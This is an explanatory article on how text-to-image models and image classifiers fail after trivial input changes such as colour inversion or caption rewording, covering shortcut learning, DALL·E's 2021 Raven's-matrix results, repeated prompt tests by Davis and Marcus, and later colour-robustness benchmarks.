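# Brittleness of text-to-image models to trivial input changes, and what it shows about learned shortcuts

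## What counts as a trivial change, and what a learned shortcut is

A text-to-image model generates images from a written description, sometimes with an image as further input. Its results can get worse after a slight change to the input, even when the task stays just as easy for a human. OpenAI reported two such cases when it presented its first DALL·E model in January 2021, one after inverting the colours of a visual puzzle and one after rewording a caption. A common explanation is that the model has learned a rule that works for the pictures and captions in its training set but fails on inputs that look different. Other causes can produce the same symptom, so we need definitions to distinguish them.

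### How the models work

Developers train text-to-image models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web by automated programs. A caption is the text paired with a training image, while a prompt is the text a user gives the finished model. The model has two main parts, a text encoder and a generator. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The generator then uses those vectors to guide the image it produces. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement today, in which developers take an already trained encoder, often from a language model, and keep it frozen while they train the generator. The generator can therefore learn to compensate for a fault in the encoder, but its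 training cannot correct that fault.

Generators follow one of two main designs. An autoregressive generator treats the picture as a sequence of tokens too, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, having been trained to predict the noise that developers added to real images. The early steps determine layout and overall shape, and the later ones fill in detail. According to *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025), the later steps cannot revise a layout once it has formed, even where it conflicts with the prompt.

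Both designs use randomness. An autoregressive model usually picks each token at random, according to predicted probabilities. In a diffusion model, a number called the seed controls the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different image for each seed. The seed has a surprisingly strong effect on the image. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a classifier that could identify the seed from the finished image with over 99.9% accuracy.

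### Inverting colours and rewording prompts

A trivial change is a change to the input that leaves the task as easy, or nearly as easy, for a human. Colour inversion is the more precisely defined of the two standard examples. A digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, which can run from 0 to 1. Inversion replaces every value x with 1 − x, as in a photographic negative. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), becomes cyan, (0, 1, 1), while black and white swap and mid-grey stays the same. The difference between two neighbouring pixels changes sign but keeps its size, since (1 − x) − (1 − y) = −(x − y). Every edge in the picture is therefore preserved, so a person can still solve an inverted puzzle made of simple shapes. Inversion is not trivial for every task, though, because people recognise faces less well in a negative. A test on portraits would mix the model's weakness with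 a difficulty that humans share.

It is harder to tell whether a rewording is trivial, because two sentences rarely mean exactly the same thing. *MetaLogic* (2025) avoids this problem by building 800 pairs of prompts from the laws of logic. Under the commutative law, "a cat and a dog" must describe the same scene as "a dog and a cat". Under De Morgan's laws, a scene without a cat or a dog is a scene without a cat and without a dog. The equivalence then doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the English means. It is still not perfect, because a reader might well expect the animal named first to be on the left.

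### What a good model should do with a changed input

When a prompt is reworded in a way that should not matter, the meaning of the output should stay the same. This is invariance. If the model has to complete a pattern of red shapes and the experimenter inverts the colours, the missing shape should be cyan. This is equivariance, where the output changes in step with the input. A model that still painted the shape red would be invariant, but its answer would be wrong. If T is inversion and f is the model, invariance means f(T(x)) = f(x) and equivariance means f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

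Sensitivity, the counterpart of invariance, means that the output's meaning changes when the input's meaning does. Testing only for invariance can be badly misleading. Spingarn and colleagues use the prompts "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box". An encoder that treats text as an unordered bag of words produces the same vectors for both, so the generator cannot distinguish them. This encoder would still pass the invariance test with the cat and the dog, because word order never reaches the generator. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this harmful indifference "excessive invariance" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

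Many text-to-image systems have relied on the text encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Each item in Winoground, a test described in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders, so a model must use word order to match them correctly. CLIP-style models score slightly above chance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that the encoder isn't forced to preserve syntax because matching a picture to its caption among many others, the task CLIP is trained on, seldom requires it. How much word order the encoder loses is debatable. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to how CLIP matches text to images, not to the text vectors themselves, which are what an image generator uses.

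### The brittleness gap, and how many images it takes to see one

The brittleness gap is the success rate on original inputs minus the success rate on trivially changed ones. Because of the random start, each success rate is an estimate from a sample of images, and small samples can show a gap where none exists.

Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of the images from the original prompt and on 45% of those from the reworded one. With n independent images per version, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is

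√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.45 × 0.55 / n).

For n = 20, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 15-point gap itself. Two equally difficult prompts would show a gap at least that large about one time in three, so the result doesn't show that one prompt is harder. For n = 400, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, which makes the same gap more than four standard errors wide, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. Comparing one good screenshot with one bad one is a test with n = 1.

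Studies appear to disagree about how much seeds matter. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) finds that certain seeds give significantly more accurate compositions than others, while *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports nearly identical scores for five different seeds on a benchmark of over a thousand prompts. Both can be true, since the luck that affects a single image averages out over a thousand. A good comparison therefore uses the same seeds for both versions of an input and spreads the images over many prompts. Four hundred images from one pair of prompts establish a gap for that pair but are weak evidence about rewording in general.

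A person or an automated judge also has to decide whether each image counts as a success, and automated judges make mistakes. *GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025), a benchmark for colour in generated images, tested seven vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures) on rendered images whose colours were known in advance. On yes-or-no questions about a set of 29 colours, the best model was right 49% of the time. A judge that errs more often on inverted images than on ordinary ones would create a brittleness gap even if the image generator did equally well on both.

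The choice of formula matters too. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measures robustness to altered wording as

(1 − |C₁ − C₂| / C₁) × 100%,

where C₁ and C₂ are the CLIPScores, CLIP's own ratings of how well image and text match, before and after the alteration. The absolute value penalises a model whose images improve after rewording just as much as one whose images deteriorate. And CLIP's indifference to word order passes straight into the score, which may miss an image that has the right objects in the wrong roles. A plain difference in success rates avoids the first problem, and avoids the second if the judge can read word order.

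### Confounding correlations and shortcuts

A confounding correlation, more commonly called a "spurious correlation", is one in which two properties occur together in the training data although neither requires the other. For example, nearly every photograph of a banana shows a yellow one, but a banana can be green or, in a drawing, blue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word "confounder" for its meaning in causal analysis, a common cause of two things. The term "confounding correlation" carries no such causal claim. The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the banana's, from those that data collection creates. If only the photographers of waterbirds signed their pictures, a signature would predict a waterbird only in that dataset.

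A shortcut is a rule that relies on a confounding correlation, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation is broken. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify by location instead of shape. More training images with the same arrangement would not have helped, because both rules would have fit them equally well.

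The survey gives two reasons why a model would settle on the shortcut when the intended rule fits the data equally well, and both carry over to images and captions. Training tends to find the simpler rule first, and it tends to favour the less noisy cue. In scraped captions, the noun is likely to be a more reliable guide to colour than the colour words are. A caption may omit the colour of the banana or mention the colour of the plate, while the word "banana" almost guarantees yellow.

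Geirhos and colleagues tied shortcuts to discriminative learning, in which a model only has to tell categories apart and can use any feature that separates them. A classifier might therefore recognise a banana by its yellow colour alone, but a generator has to produce the shape as well. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses this contrast to argue for classifying images with generative models. That work goes from image to label, however, while a text-to-image model goes from text to image. Given the prompt "a banana", a text-to-image model should produce a yellow one, because it was trained to reproduce that correlation. The shortcut shows only when the prompt says "a blue banana" and the model still produces a yellow one. Consistent with this, colour accuracy in *GenColorBench* was lower for fruit, vegetables and animals than for clothes, vehicles and furniture, whose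 colours vary freely.

Huberman and colleagues explicitly extend the idea to generators. They say two ideas in a prompt conflict when the model associates one with something the other rules out. For example, models associate ducks with water and polar bears with snow. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the diffusion model FLUX laid out a night scene with a moon in its early steps, and the later steps did not change it to match "midday". The researchers then ran the early steps with "dog" and "bird" in place of "wolf" and "bat", switched back to the original prompt, and got a wolf and a bat in daylight. This is better evidence than a list of odd pictures, because the researchers changed only the suspected words and the night scene disappeared. But they selected this example, and it shows that the association is in the model without tracing it to particular training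 images.

### Four explanations for the same failure

A measured drop after a trivial change has at least four possible explanations, and they can hold together.

Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to rule out. It is the variation between images generated from the same prompt with different random seeds. If it alone causes the gap between two prompts, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows, and a new set of seeds is as likely to reverse the gap as to repeat it.

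Encoding mismatch means that the component that turns text or pixels into numbers represents unusual inputs badly. If this is the cause, the damage should be visible before any image is generated, and repairing the encoding should fix the failure without changing the generator. For example, designers specify colours by codes such as #FF5733, which common text encoders break into meaningless pieces ("#", "FF", "57", "33"). In *NumColor*, Butt, Hernández and colleagues (2026) trained 6,707 replacement vectors for colours and left both encoder and generator frozen. Accuracy on numerical colours rose four- to ninefold across five models, so the generators could already produce these colours. The paper also names a second cause, the rarity of such codes in captions. For inverted images, the analogous check is to encode one, decode it straight away, and see whether it comes back intact.

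The age of the model probably matters when a prompt is reworded. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector with the average of that word's vectors at the same position in unrelated sentences, which preserves the word and its position but erases the rest of the prompt. They tested three recent diffusion models built on transformers, the architecture of today's language models. For most of these models and benchmarks, an automated judge found the images no worse than the ordinary ones in at least 65% of comparisons. For two older models with a different design, the U-Net, the figures were 0.2% and 4%. In the newer systems, the generator therefore seems to do most of the parsing, so a failure after rewording is harder to attribute to the encoder. The older models may have failed because they need the context that the averaging erased, or because they can't handle vectors unlike any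 in their training. When the two designs were compared with the same frozen encoder, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, with 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net.

Thin coverage means that the training data held too few examples of some kind of input, with no misleading cue involved. Negatives are rare on the web, for example, and so are some phrasings. If thin coverage explains the errors, they should scatter rather than lean towards one wrong answer, and the performance gap should depend on how many examples of the changed kind the training set contained, regardless of what else those examples had in common.

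If a model has learned a shortcut, its errors should follow the correlation it learned. A model that associates bananas with yellow should respond to a prompt for a blue banana by drawing a yellow one, rather than a green or smudged one. The gap in accuracy between prompts for yellow and blue bananas should grow with the strength of the correlation, even when the training data contains plenty of bananas. Adding a modest number of blue bananas to the training data would therefore narrow the gap, while adding another million yellow ones would not.

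Poor coverage and learned correlation are the hardest to separate because they nearly always occur together in scraped data. Blue bananas, for example, are rare because bananas are yellow. *GenColorBench* (Butt et al.) attributes models' colour errors to associations in the training data, citing counts of colour words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web-scraped dataset. These counts measure coverage, though. Measuring correlation would require counting how often each colour word occurs with each object. Fixing the errors by adding training data doesn't by itself identify the cause either. A colour-inverted photograph of a banana adds both a negative and a blue banana to the training set, so it improves coverage and weakens the correlation at the same time. A decisive comparison needs two objects with equally few blue examples, one otherwise always yellow and the other found in every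 other colour. If the model can generate the second in blue but not the first, the correlation is the cause.

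## What OpenAI observed in DALL·E in 2021

The early reports of brittleness to rewording and to colour inversion both come from OpenAI's *DALL·E*, the blog post that introduced the model on 5 January 2021. The current version of the page still includes the remark about rewording. It no longer includes the passage on colour inversion or the puzzle results that passage belongs to, but both are in an archived copy from November 2021.

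DALL·E is a single transformer, unlike most current systems, which have a two-part design. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) describe training its 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 250 million image–text pairs from the internet. The model is autoregressive, and continues a caption of up to 256 tokens with 1,024 image tokens in the same sequence. Its trouble with captions therefore can't come from a frozen text encoder, although CLIP later ranks the images it generates.

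### Rewording a caption

In one of its harder prompts, OpenAI asked DALL·E for a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. The model has to draw all four garments and put each colour on the right one. OpenAI reported that DALL·E had some control over the attributes and positions of a few objects, but that its success could depend on how the caption was phrased. As the number of objects grew, it mixed up their colours and its success rate fell sharply. In these scenes, other captions with the same meaning often produced no correct image. Ramesh and colleagues saw similar confusion with a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog. Sometimes both animals wore sweaters, and sometimes the hedgehog was walking a smaller hedgehog.

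OpenAI published no success rates for the rewordings, so it matters how it selected the images. For each caption in the post's interactive examples, OpenAI generated 512 images, used CLIP to score them against the caption, and displayed the top 32. This selection can hide large differences in how reliably the model handles different wordings. If CLIP could pick out correct images perfectly, all 32 would be correct whenever at least 32 of the 512 were, which takes a success rate of only 6.25%. A caption that worked 60% of the time would then look no better than a paraphrase that worked 10% of the time.

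CLIP is a much worse judge than that, particularly here, because its scores depend little on which colour goes with which object, and this creates the opposite problem. Four colours can go on four garments in 24 ways, only one of which is right. If DALL·E assigned the colours at random and CLIP's ranking ignored the assignment, the chance that all 32 displayed images were wrong would be (23/24)³², or about 26%. About one paraphrase in four would then show no correct image even if the wording made no difference. Rewording the caption also changes the ranking, because CLIP scores the images against the new caption. A worse set of 32 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DALL·E generated worse images.

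If the researchers tried several captions and kept the one that worked best, paraphrases of it would tend to look worse simply because they hadn't been selected for success. OpenAI said it didn't hand-pick the displayed samples, apart from thumbnails and standalone pictures, but it didn't say the same about the captions. This doesn't make the observation wrong, and later paraphrase benchmarks have measured the same weakness, but we can't tell from the 2021 remark how large the effect was.

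In the archived copy, OpenAI also reports that repeating the caption, sometimes with alternative phrasings, made the results more consistent for several of the examples. Repeating parts of the caption also helped when the model had to write words inside the picture. A human illustrator would learn nothing new from the repetition, so this is another trivial change that affected the output, though here it helped. It suggests that DALL·E could often draw what a caption described but did so unreliably when the caption stated it only once. It also suggests that OpenAI tuned some of its published captions.

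OpenAI trained the model on one kind of trivial variation in text. Ramesh and colleagues used BPE dropout at a rate of 10%, which randomly changes how words are split into tokens, so the same word could appear as different tokens during training. They describe no comparable variation in how captions were phrased.

### Completing a Raven's matrix

The colour test grew out of an unexpected ability. Given the top part of an image, such as a photograph of a cat, and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch below, DALL·E could often complete the image suitably, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do this. OpenAI then tested it on Raven's progressive matrices, a visual IQ test widely used in the 20th century. Each puzzle is an arrangement of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker works out the rule and picks the missing piece from several options.

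DALL·E had to draw the missing piece instead, a task The Next Web (2021) described as completing the lower right corner of the grid. Hua and Kunda (2019), in *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven’s Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test*, had already treated the puzzles as image completion for generative models. *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (2020) points out that this is harder than the task people face, because the model never sees the options.

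DALL·E's image format made the test easy to set up. A separate network, the image tokeniser, compresses a 256 × 256 pixel picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each covering roughly 8 × 8 pixels and drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. The transformer predicts the tokens row by row from the top left, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. To pose a puzzle, the experimenter holds the tokens of the known panels fixed and lets the model predict those in the missing corner. If a three-by-three matrix filled the whole picture, the missing panel would take up about 114 of the 1,024 tokens. The row-by-row order handicaps the model, which must draw the top of the missing panel without access to the lower part of the panel beside it. This handicap is the same whatever the colours, so it can't explain a gap between the two versions.

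OpenAI reported that DALL·E could often solve puzzles that involve continuing a simple pattern or basic geometric reasoning, such as those in sets B and C. It sometimes solved those in set D, which require recognising permutations or applying Boolean operations (for example, keeping only the lines that two panels share). It got almost none of set E right.

OpenAI then ran each set again with the colours inverted. Performance generally fell, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model's capabilities "may be brittle in unexpected ways". Set E can have contributed very little to that fall, since DALL·E had got hardly any of it right with the original colours.

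The surviving text gives no scores for either version, so we cannot calculate the size of the drop. It also omits how OpenAI sampled the answers and how close a drawing had to be to count as correct. If OpenAI used CLIP to select among completions here too, CLIP's difficulty with negatives could account for some of the drop.

OpenAI assumed that inversion "should pose no additional difficulty for a human". This is very plausible for abstract patterns, but researchers can measure human accuracy on negatives, and OpenAI neither reported nor cited such a measurement.

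### Why an inverted line drawing might be harder

OpenAI tested none of the possible causes of the drop, so what follows is analysis of how the four explanations would apply.

Chance could explain some of the fall because the test is small. Each set in the standard form of Raven's test has 12 puzzles, so a fall from eight solved to five would be a difference of three puzzles. Chance would be a less likely explanation if scores fell in several sets. OpenAI's word "generally" may mean that they did, but there is no way to check without the scores.

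The image tokeniser is a more interesting possible cause. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on the same web images as the transformer, and they acknowledge that its compression sometimes loses or distorts thin lines in an illustration. Raven's puzzles consist largely of such lines. This would affect both versions of a puzzle, so it would produce a gap only if the tokeniser handled light lines on a dark ground worse than dark lines on a light ground. Most drawings on the web are probably dark on light, so the tokeniser could easily have learned to reserve more tokens for dark strokes. The encode-and-decode check would settle this without the transformer, and OpenAI released the tokeniser's code.

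Even a perfect reconstruction would not rule out the tokens as part of the cause. Inversion is simple arithmetic on pixels, but it replaces one set of tokens with another, and nothing in the format links the token for a black corner on white to the one for a white corner on black. The transformer has to learn that relation from examples. If it has seen few inverted diagrams, what it learned about continuing a pattern in one set of tokens may not carry over to the other. The failure would then come from too few examples in the training data, and the token format would make it worse.

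There is some evidence that DALL·E did worse on images unlike everyday pictures. Ramesh and colleagues compared it with earlier systems using FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, DALL·E came within 2 points of the best earlier system. On a specialised dataset of birds, it was nearly 40 points behind. The researchers speculated that a model was less likely to do well on such a dataset without training on it. Inverted puzzles are even more unusual. But the study compared different systems, not two versions of the same task, so it only loosely supports the thin-coverage explanation.

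A shortcut would require a misleading cue. The obvious candidate is a light background, which most diagrams have but don't need. A model relying on this cue would tend to fill the missing corner of an inverted puzzle with a white patch or dark lines, while a model that had merely seen too few inverted images would make more varied mistakes. OpenAI's text does not describe the wrong answers, so we can't check them for either pattern.

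One could also test the idea by recolouring the puzzles in unusual colours that keep the lines darker than the background, such as dark green on pale pink. If the model did as badly on these as on the inverted puzzles, unfamiliar colours could explain the drop. If it did badly only when light and dark were swapped, the explanation would have to involve that reversal, though inverted images might still be rarer in the training data than pink diagrams. Based on what OpenAI published, thin coverage in the training data seems the safer guess, because it needs no additional assumption about what the model learned.

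### The same odd prompts from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI's remarks concern a single research model. The longest-running informal record for public products comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who have tried the same prompts on successive systems. In *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, Davis (2022) tested DALL·E 2 with prompts such as a rabbit with four ears and a gold airplane with purple wings. Marcus had run similar tests a month earlier.

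In November 2024 they repeated 17 of these prompts in ChatGPT-4o, which then used DALL·E 3 to make images. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) gives the full record. If the first image was wrong, the tester explained the problem and asked again, usually stopping after the third image. A request for a violin without a bridge produced three almost identical violins, all with bridges. The accompanying text correctly stated that the strings would lie flat against the body, so the language model had apparently processed the request and the failure came later, when the image was made. Marcus and Davis (2024) counted 13 prompts that failed on every attempt and judged the improvement since 2022 slight.

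The next rerun, in July 2025, went much better. Davis (2025), in a second report under the same title, found that ChatGPT-4o now failed on four of the 17 prompts and on a new one that asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. It drew the four-eared rabbit at the first attempt and the violin without a bridge, but it still gave the airplane both its own wings and the eagle's wings that were meant to replace them. Davis, in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, lists no later rerun as of May 2026, so the series provides little evidence about current systems. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found that a newer version's labelled bicycle looked more impressive at first sight but still had several parts mislabelled. He conceded that the average person couldn't complete his harder bicycle task either, which makes it a poor test of trivial changes.

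The improvement by July 2025 is probably real for these prompts. Davis counted 11 earlier failures, of which seven became successes, and he reported no change in the other direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all seven would be improvements less than 1% of the time. But Davis had originally counted 13 failures in the same November 2024 run, and his verdicts on individual images had changed. He first called the opening attempt at the gold airplane "close" and later called it arguably correct. With only 17 prompts, two changed verdicts shift the failure rate by 12 percentage points.

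Repeating each prompt would help. In January 2024, Surge AI, a data-labelling company, made ten images for each of five prompts and judged all ten wrong for three of the prompts. Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and a single conversation is much weaker evidence. The Davis and Marcus prompts had also been public since 2022, so a later success might mean that a developer had worked on well-known failures. Marcus and Davis also warned against reading too much into a small number of examples.

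These prompts test sensitivity rather than invariance, however many samples are drawn, because asking for four ears instead of two changes the meaning. The errors lean towards the ordinary object, as expected if the model had learned a shortcut. The rabbit kept its two ears and the violin kept its bridge. But a model that had seen too few four-eared rabbits to learn what the phrase means might also draw an ordinary one.

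## Controlled tests of colour inversion and other colour changes

Researchers measured the effect of colour inversion well before DALL·E, using image classifiers, which only have to name what a picture shows. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small convolutional networks on ordinary pictures, then tested them on negatives made by replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image and uses their responses to classify it. The study used three datasets in which inversion leaves the right answer unchanged: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10), and 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB).

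### Classifiers that fail on negatives

Accuracy fell steeply on all three datasets, while ten people who sorted the traffic signs lost only one or two points.

| Pictures and who classified them | Ordinary | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Digits, network trained with shifted and mirrored copies | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Animals and vehicles, deepest network | 84.01% | 47.88% |
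| Traffic signs in colour, network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Traffic signs in greyscale, network | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| Traffic signs in colour, ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |
| Traffic signs in greyscale, ten people | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The ten people had a chart of the signs in front of them and did not know that some pictures would be negatives. Hosseini and colleagues don't report how many pictures each person sorted, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference between a loss of about 1 point and a loss of 86 points.

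Swapping light and dark was enough to make the network fail, even without a colour change such as red turning into cyan. A network trained and tested on greyscale signs did just as badly when the signs were inverted.

The CIFAR-10 networks handled negative images best, which Hosseini and colleagues attribute to the variety of colours within each class. Birds come in many colours while stop signs all look alike, so only the photographs should train a network to disregard colour. Guessing succeeds more often with ten classes than with 43, so the raw accuracies are hard to compare, but the order stays the same after correcting for this. With the same eight-layer network, about half of the advantage over guessing remained on negative photographs and about 9% on negative signs. The datasets also differ in much besides colour, so a cleaner test would vary the colours within one dataset and keep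 everything else fixed.

When the researchers trained networks from scratch on negatives alone, the networks learned to classify negatives and did poorly on ordinary pictures. Performance depended on which kind of image the training set contained, so negatives are not harder in themselves. This result fits both thin coverage and a learned shortcut. The two explanations can't be separated using MNIST, because every digit is a light stroke on a dark background, which gives the training set both a perfect confounding correlation and no examples of the opposite case. The network's errors leaned towards 4 and 6, which might suggest a misleading cue, but the researchers identified no cue that would connect dark strokes with those digits.

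Data augmentation with shifted and mirrored copies of the training digits lowered accuracy on negatives from about 35% to 12%, barely above guessing, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 99%. The drop was consistent when the researchers repeated the experiment. All the added copies had light strokes on a dark background, so they left the correlation intact. This explains why the copies didn't help, but not why they lowered accuracy on negatives. The researchers' explanation, that the network "semantically" overfitted to its training data, mostly restates the finding. Mirroring is also an odd choice for digits, because a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2, so the harm may not extend to better-chosen alterations.

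Hosseini and colleagues introduced the term "semantic adversarial example" for a transformed input that a person still recognises as the same object but the model misclassifies. Ordinary adversarial examples change the pixels too little for a person to notice, whereas colour inversion changes almost every pixel, often by a lot, and the attacker needs no access to the model.

### What the classifiers relied on

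Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the failure to the first layer of the network. A standard filter there adds up weighted pixel values. It therefore responds to an edge between particular colours, such as light on the left and dark on the right, and not to edges in general. Le and Kayal replaced these filters with units that compute

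Σ α_c |w · (p_c − m_c)| + b,

summed over the three colour channels c. Here p_c is a small patch of the image in one channel, m_c is the average of that patch, w is a learned filter that all three channels share, α_c is a positive weight for the channel and b is a constant. Inversion flips the sign of p_c − m_c, and the absolute value discards the sign. The unit therefore gives exactly the same response to a patch and to its negative.

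On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy fell from 82.8% on ordinary pictures to 32.7% on negatives. With the new units, it fell only from 77.5% to 76.3%. Training the standard network on randomly colour-shifted copies raised its accuracy on negatives only to 51.3%. The result with the new units is good evidence that the standard network had relied on absolute colour, since nearly all of the loss disappeared once the first layer no longer passed that information on. The new units also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about five points, because colour is a useful cue there.

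Inversion changes hue and brightness together. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating hue by blending 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled pictures, with each of 27 flat colours. Blending in a fixed proportion reduces contrast equally whatever the colour, so black, grey and white can serve as controls. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, identified 85.8% of the original photographs and between 79% and 83% of those blended with a neutral shade. Its accuracy fell to 51.7% with pure green and 49.3% with magenta. Hu and Shi infer that green has such a large effect because the training set contains too many green pictures, but magenta lowered this network's accuracy slightly more. The effect also depends heavily on the network, as the same green tint lowered accuracy by 9 points for GoogLeNet and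 60 for AlexNet.

People handle tints far better than neural networks do. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) showed 65 people 15 examples of each of seven kinds of primate and fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the same pictures. They then tested both groups on new pictures under a strong red, green or blue overlay. The median person scored 85.7% on natural pictures and 81.0% on tinted ones, while the networks scored 76% to 81% on natural pictures and 24% to 52% on tinted ones. Only 21 pictures had a colour overlay, too few to rank the networks reliably, but the median person missed four and the networks missed between 10 and 16.

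### Vision-language models in 2026

The networks in these studies are small or old by current standards. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested nine newer open-weight vision-language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They inverted the colours of the pictures in two multiple-choice tests and left the questions unchanged. On MMBench, where the answer usually depends on what is visible, average accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points from a starting level between 85% and 91%. Flipping the pictures upside down lowered accuracy by about as much. On MMMU-Pro, which has specialist questions from many subjects, the loss from colour inversion was 1.4 points.

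Some of that loss may come from correct answers being marked wrong. The researchers kept the answer key fixed, so a model shown an inverted red car is marked wrong if it answers "cyan". Swapping the colour channels also makes the key wrong for many colour questions, and greyscale removes hue altogether, yet each lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Colour questions therefore probably explain less than half of the 10-point drop. This is only an estimate, because inversion also exchanges black and white, which the other two alterations leave alone. Rescoring the test without its colour questions would give a firmer answer, and testing people on the same inverted pictures would show how much of the remaining drop humans share.

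Saxena and colleagues conclude that perception tasks depend on absolute colour relationships and reasoning tasks don't. However, the models hardly needed the pictures for MMMU-Pro. Removing them lowered scores by 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Inversion removed about 12% of the pictures' contribution on MMMU-Pro and 22% on MMBench. This difference of degree gives little reason to think that visual reasoning is immune to inversion.

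*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models on 500 images modelled on the Ishihara test for colour blindness, and included human participants. The models had trouble reading the numbers hidden in the patterns. Colour separates each number from its background, so the test measures how well a model distinguishes colours, not whether it can cope with a colour change that shouldn't matter.

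### From naming a picture to completing one

These findings apply only partly to generators. A classifier should give the same label when an image's colours are inverted (invariance), but a generator completing an inverted puzzle must invert its output to match (equivariance), so a solution for one may not suit the other. For example, Le and Kayal's edge units respond identically to a picture and its negative. That is ideal for recognising the object, but a generator that received only their output could not tell which colours to paint.

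An image tokeniser or any other learned image encoder could also learn features tied to one arrangement of light and dark if it is trained mostly on that arrangement. However, the size of a classifier's drop in performance doesn't carry over to a generator. A classifier receives a single picture with no sign that its colours are unusual, while a generator completing a puzzle can see several examples of the colours in the other panels. But the generator has to draw a whole panel correctly, while the classifier only has to pick a label.

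Scoring is also harder, because a generator can draw the wrong pattern or draw the right pattern in the original colours. Inverting a picture twice restores it, so a tester can invert the model's answer and check whether the result matches the solution to the ordinary puzzle. Marking shape and colour separately would distinguish a model that failed to apply the rule from one that applied it but used the wrong colours.

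### Colour tests of current generators

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Veo 3, a video model from Google, segmented photographs better when the prompt asked for the background to fade to green instead of white. In both versions, the model had to cover each object in 50 photographs with its own flat colour. The researchers scored each result by dividing the area shared by the drawn and true shapes by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. Using the best frame from ten videos per photograph, they measured a score of 0.74 with green and 0.66 with white. They suggest that the widespread use of green screens may explain the difference.

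The gap between green and white backgrounds could reflect a learned association, since green screens often surround objects that someone wants to cut out. A person colouring in the objects would probably find both versions equally easy, though the study gives no human score. The scoring method could also explain the gap. The researchers' program assigned each pixel to an object by its hue, and white has no hue. Image software commonly gives white the same hue value as red, so the program could have counted white background as part of a reddish object. Checking the shapes by hand would show how much of the gap is due to Veo 3. The experiment also isn't an inversion test, because it changed the colour requested in the prompt and left the input picture unchanged.

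Wiedemer and colleagues also tested colour changes within a puzzle. They showed Veo 3 an object and an altered version of it, then asked it to alter another object in the same way. They used 50 puzzles for each of four kinds of change: colour, size, reflection and rotation. Veo 3 could complete examples of colour and size changes. On reflections and rotations it scored below the one-in-three chance level, and it tended to mirror or turn the object along the wrong axis. These scores fell further when the researchers took a majority vote over several attempts, which rules out sampling noise as the cause. The colour result is encouraging for equivariance because it means a generator can copy a colour change from an example. But the colour change was itself the rule to work out, so the result doesn't show whether Veo 3 could still follow another rule if the colours of the whole picture were inverted.

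Image generators vary widely on this kind of task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, set 326 matrix puzzles and 240 analogies involving attributes such as colour and size. The models had to draw each answer without seeing any options, as DALL·E did in 2021, and a language model marked the drawings against a written rubric. These are the scores of three of the models:

| Model | Matrix puzzles | Attribute analogies |
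|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 57.6 | 69.9 |
| GPT Image 1 | 36.9 | 22.3 |
| FLUX.2 (open weights) | 34.3 | 11.0 |

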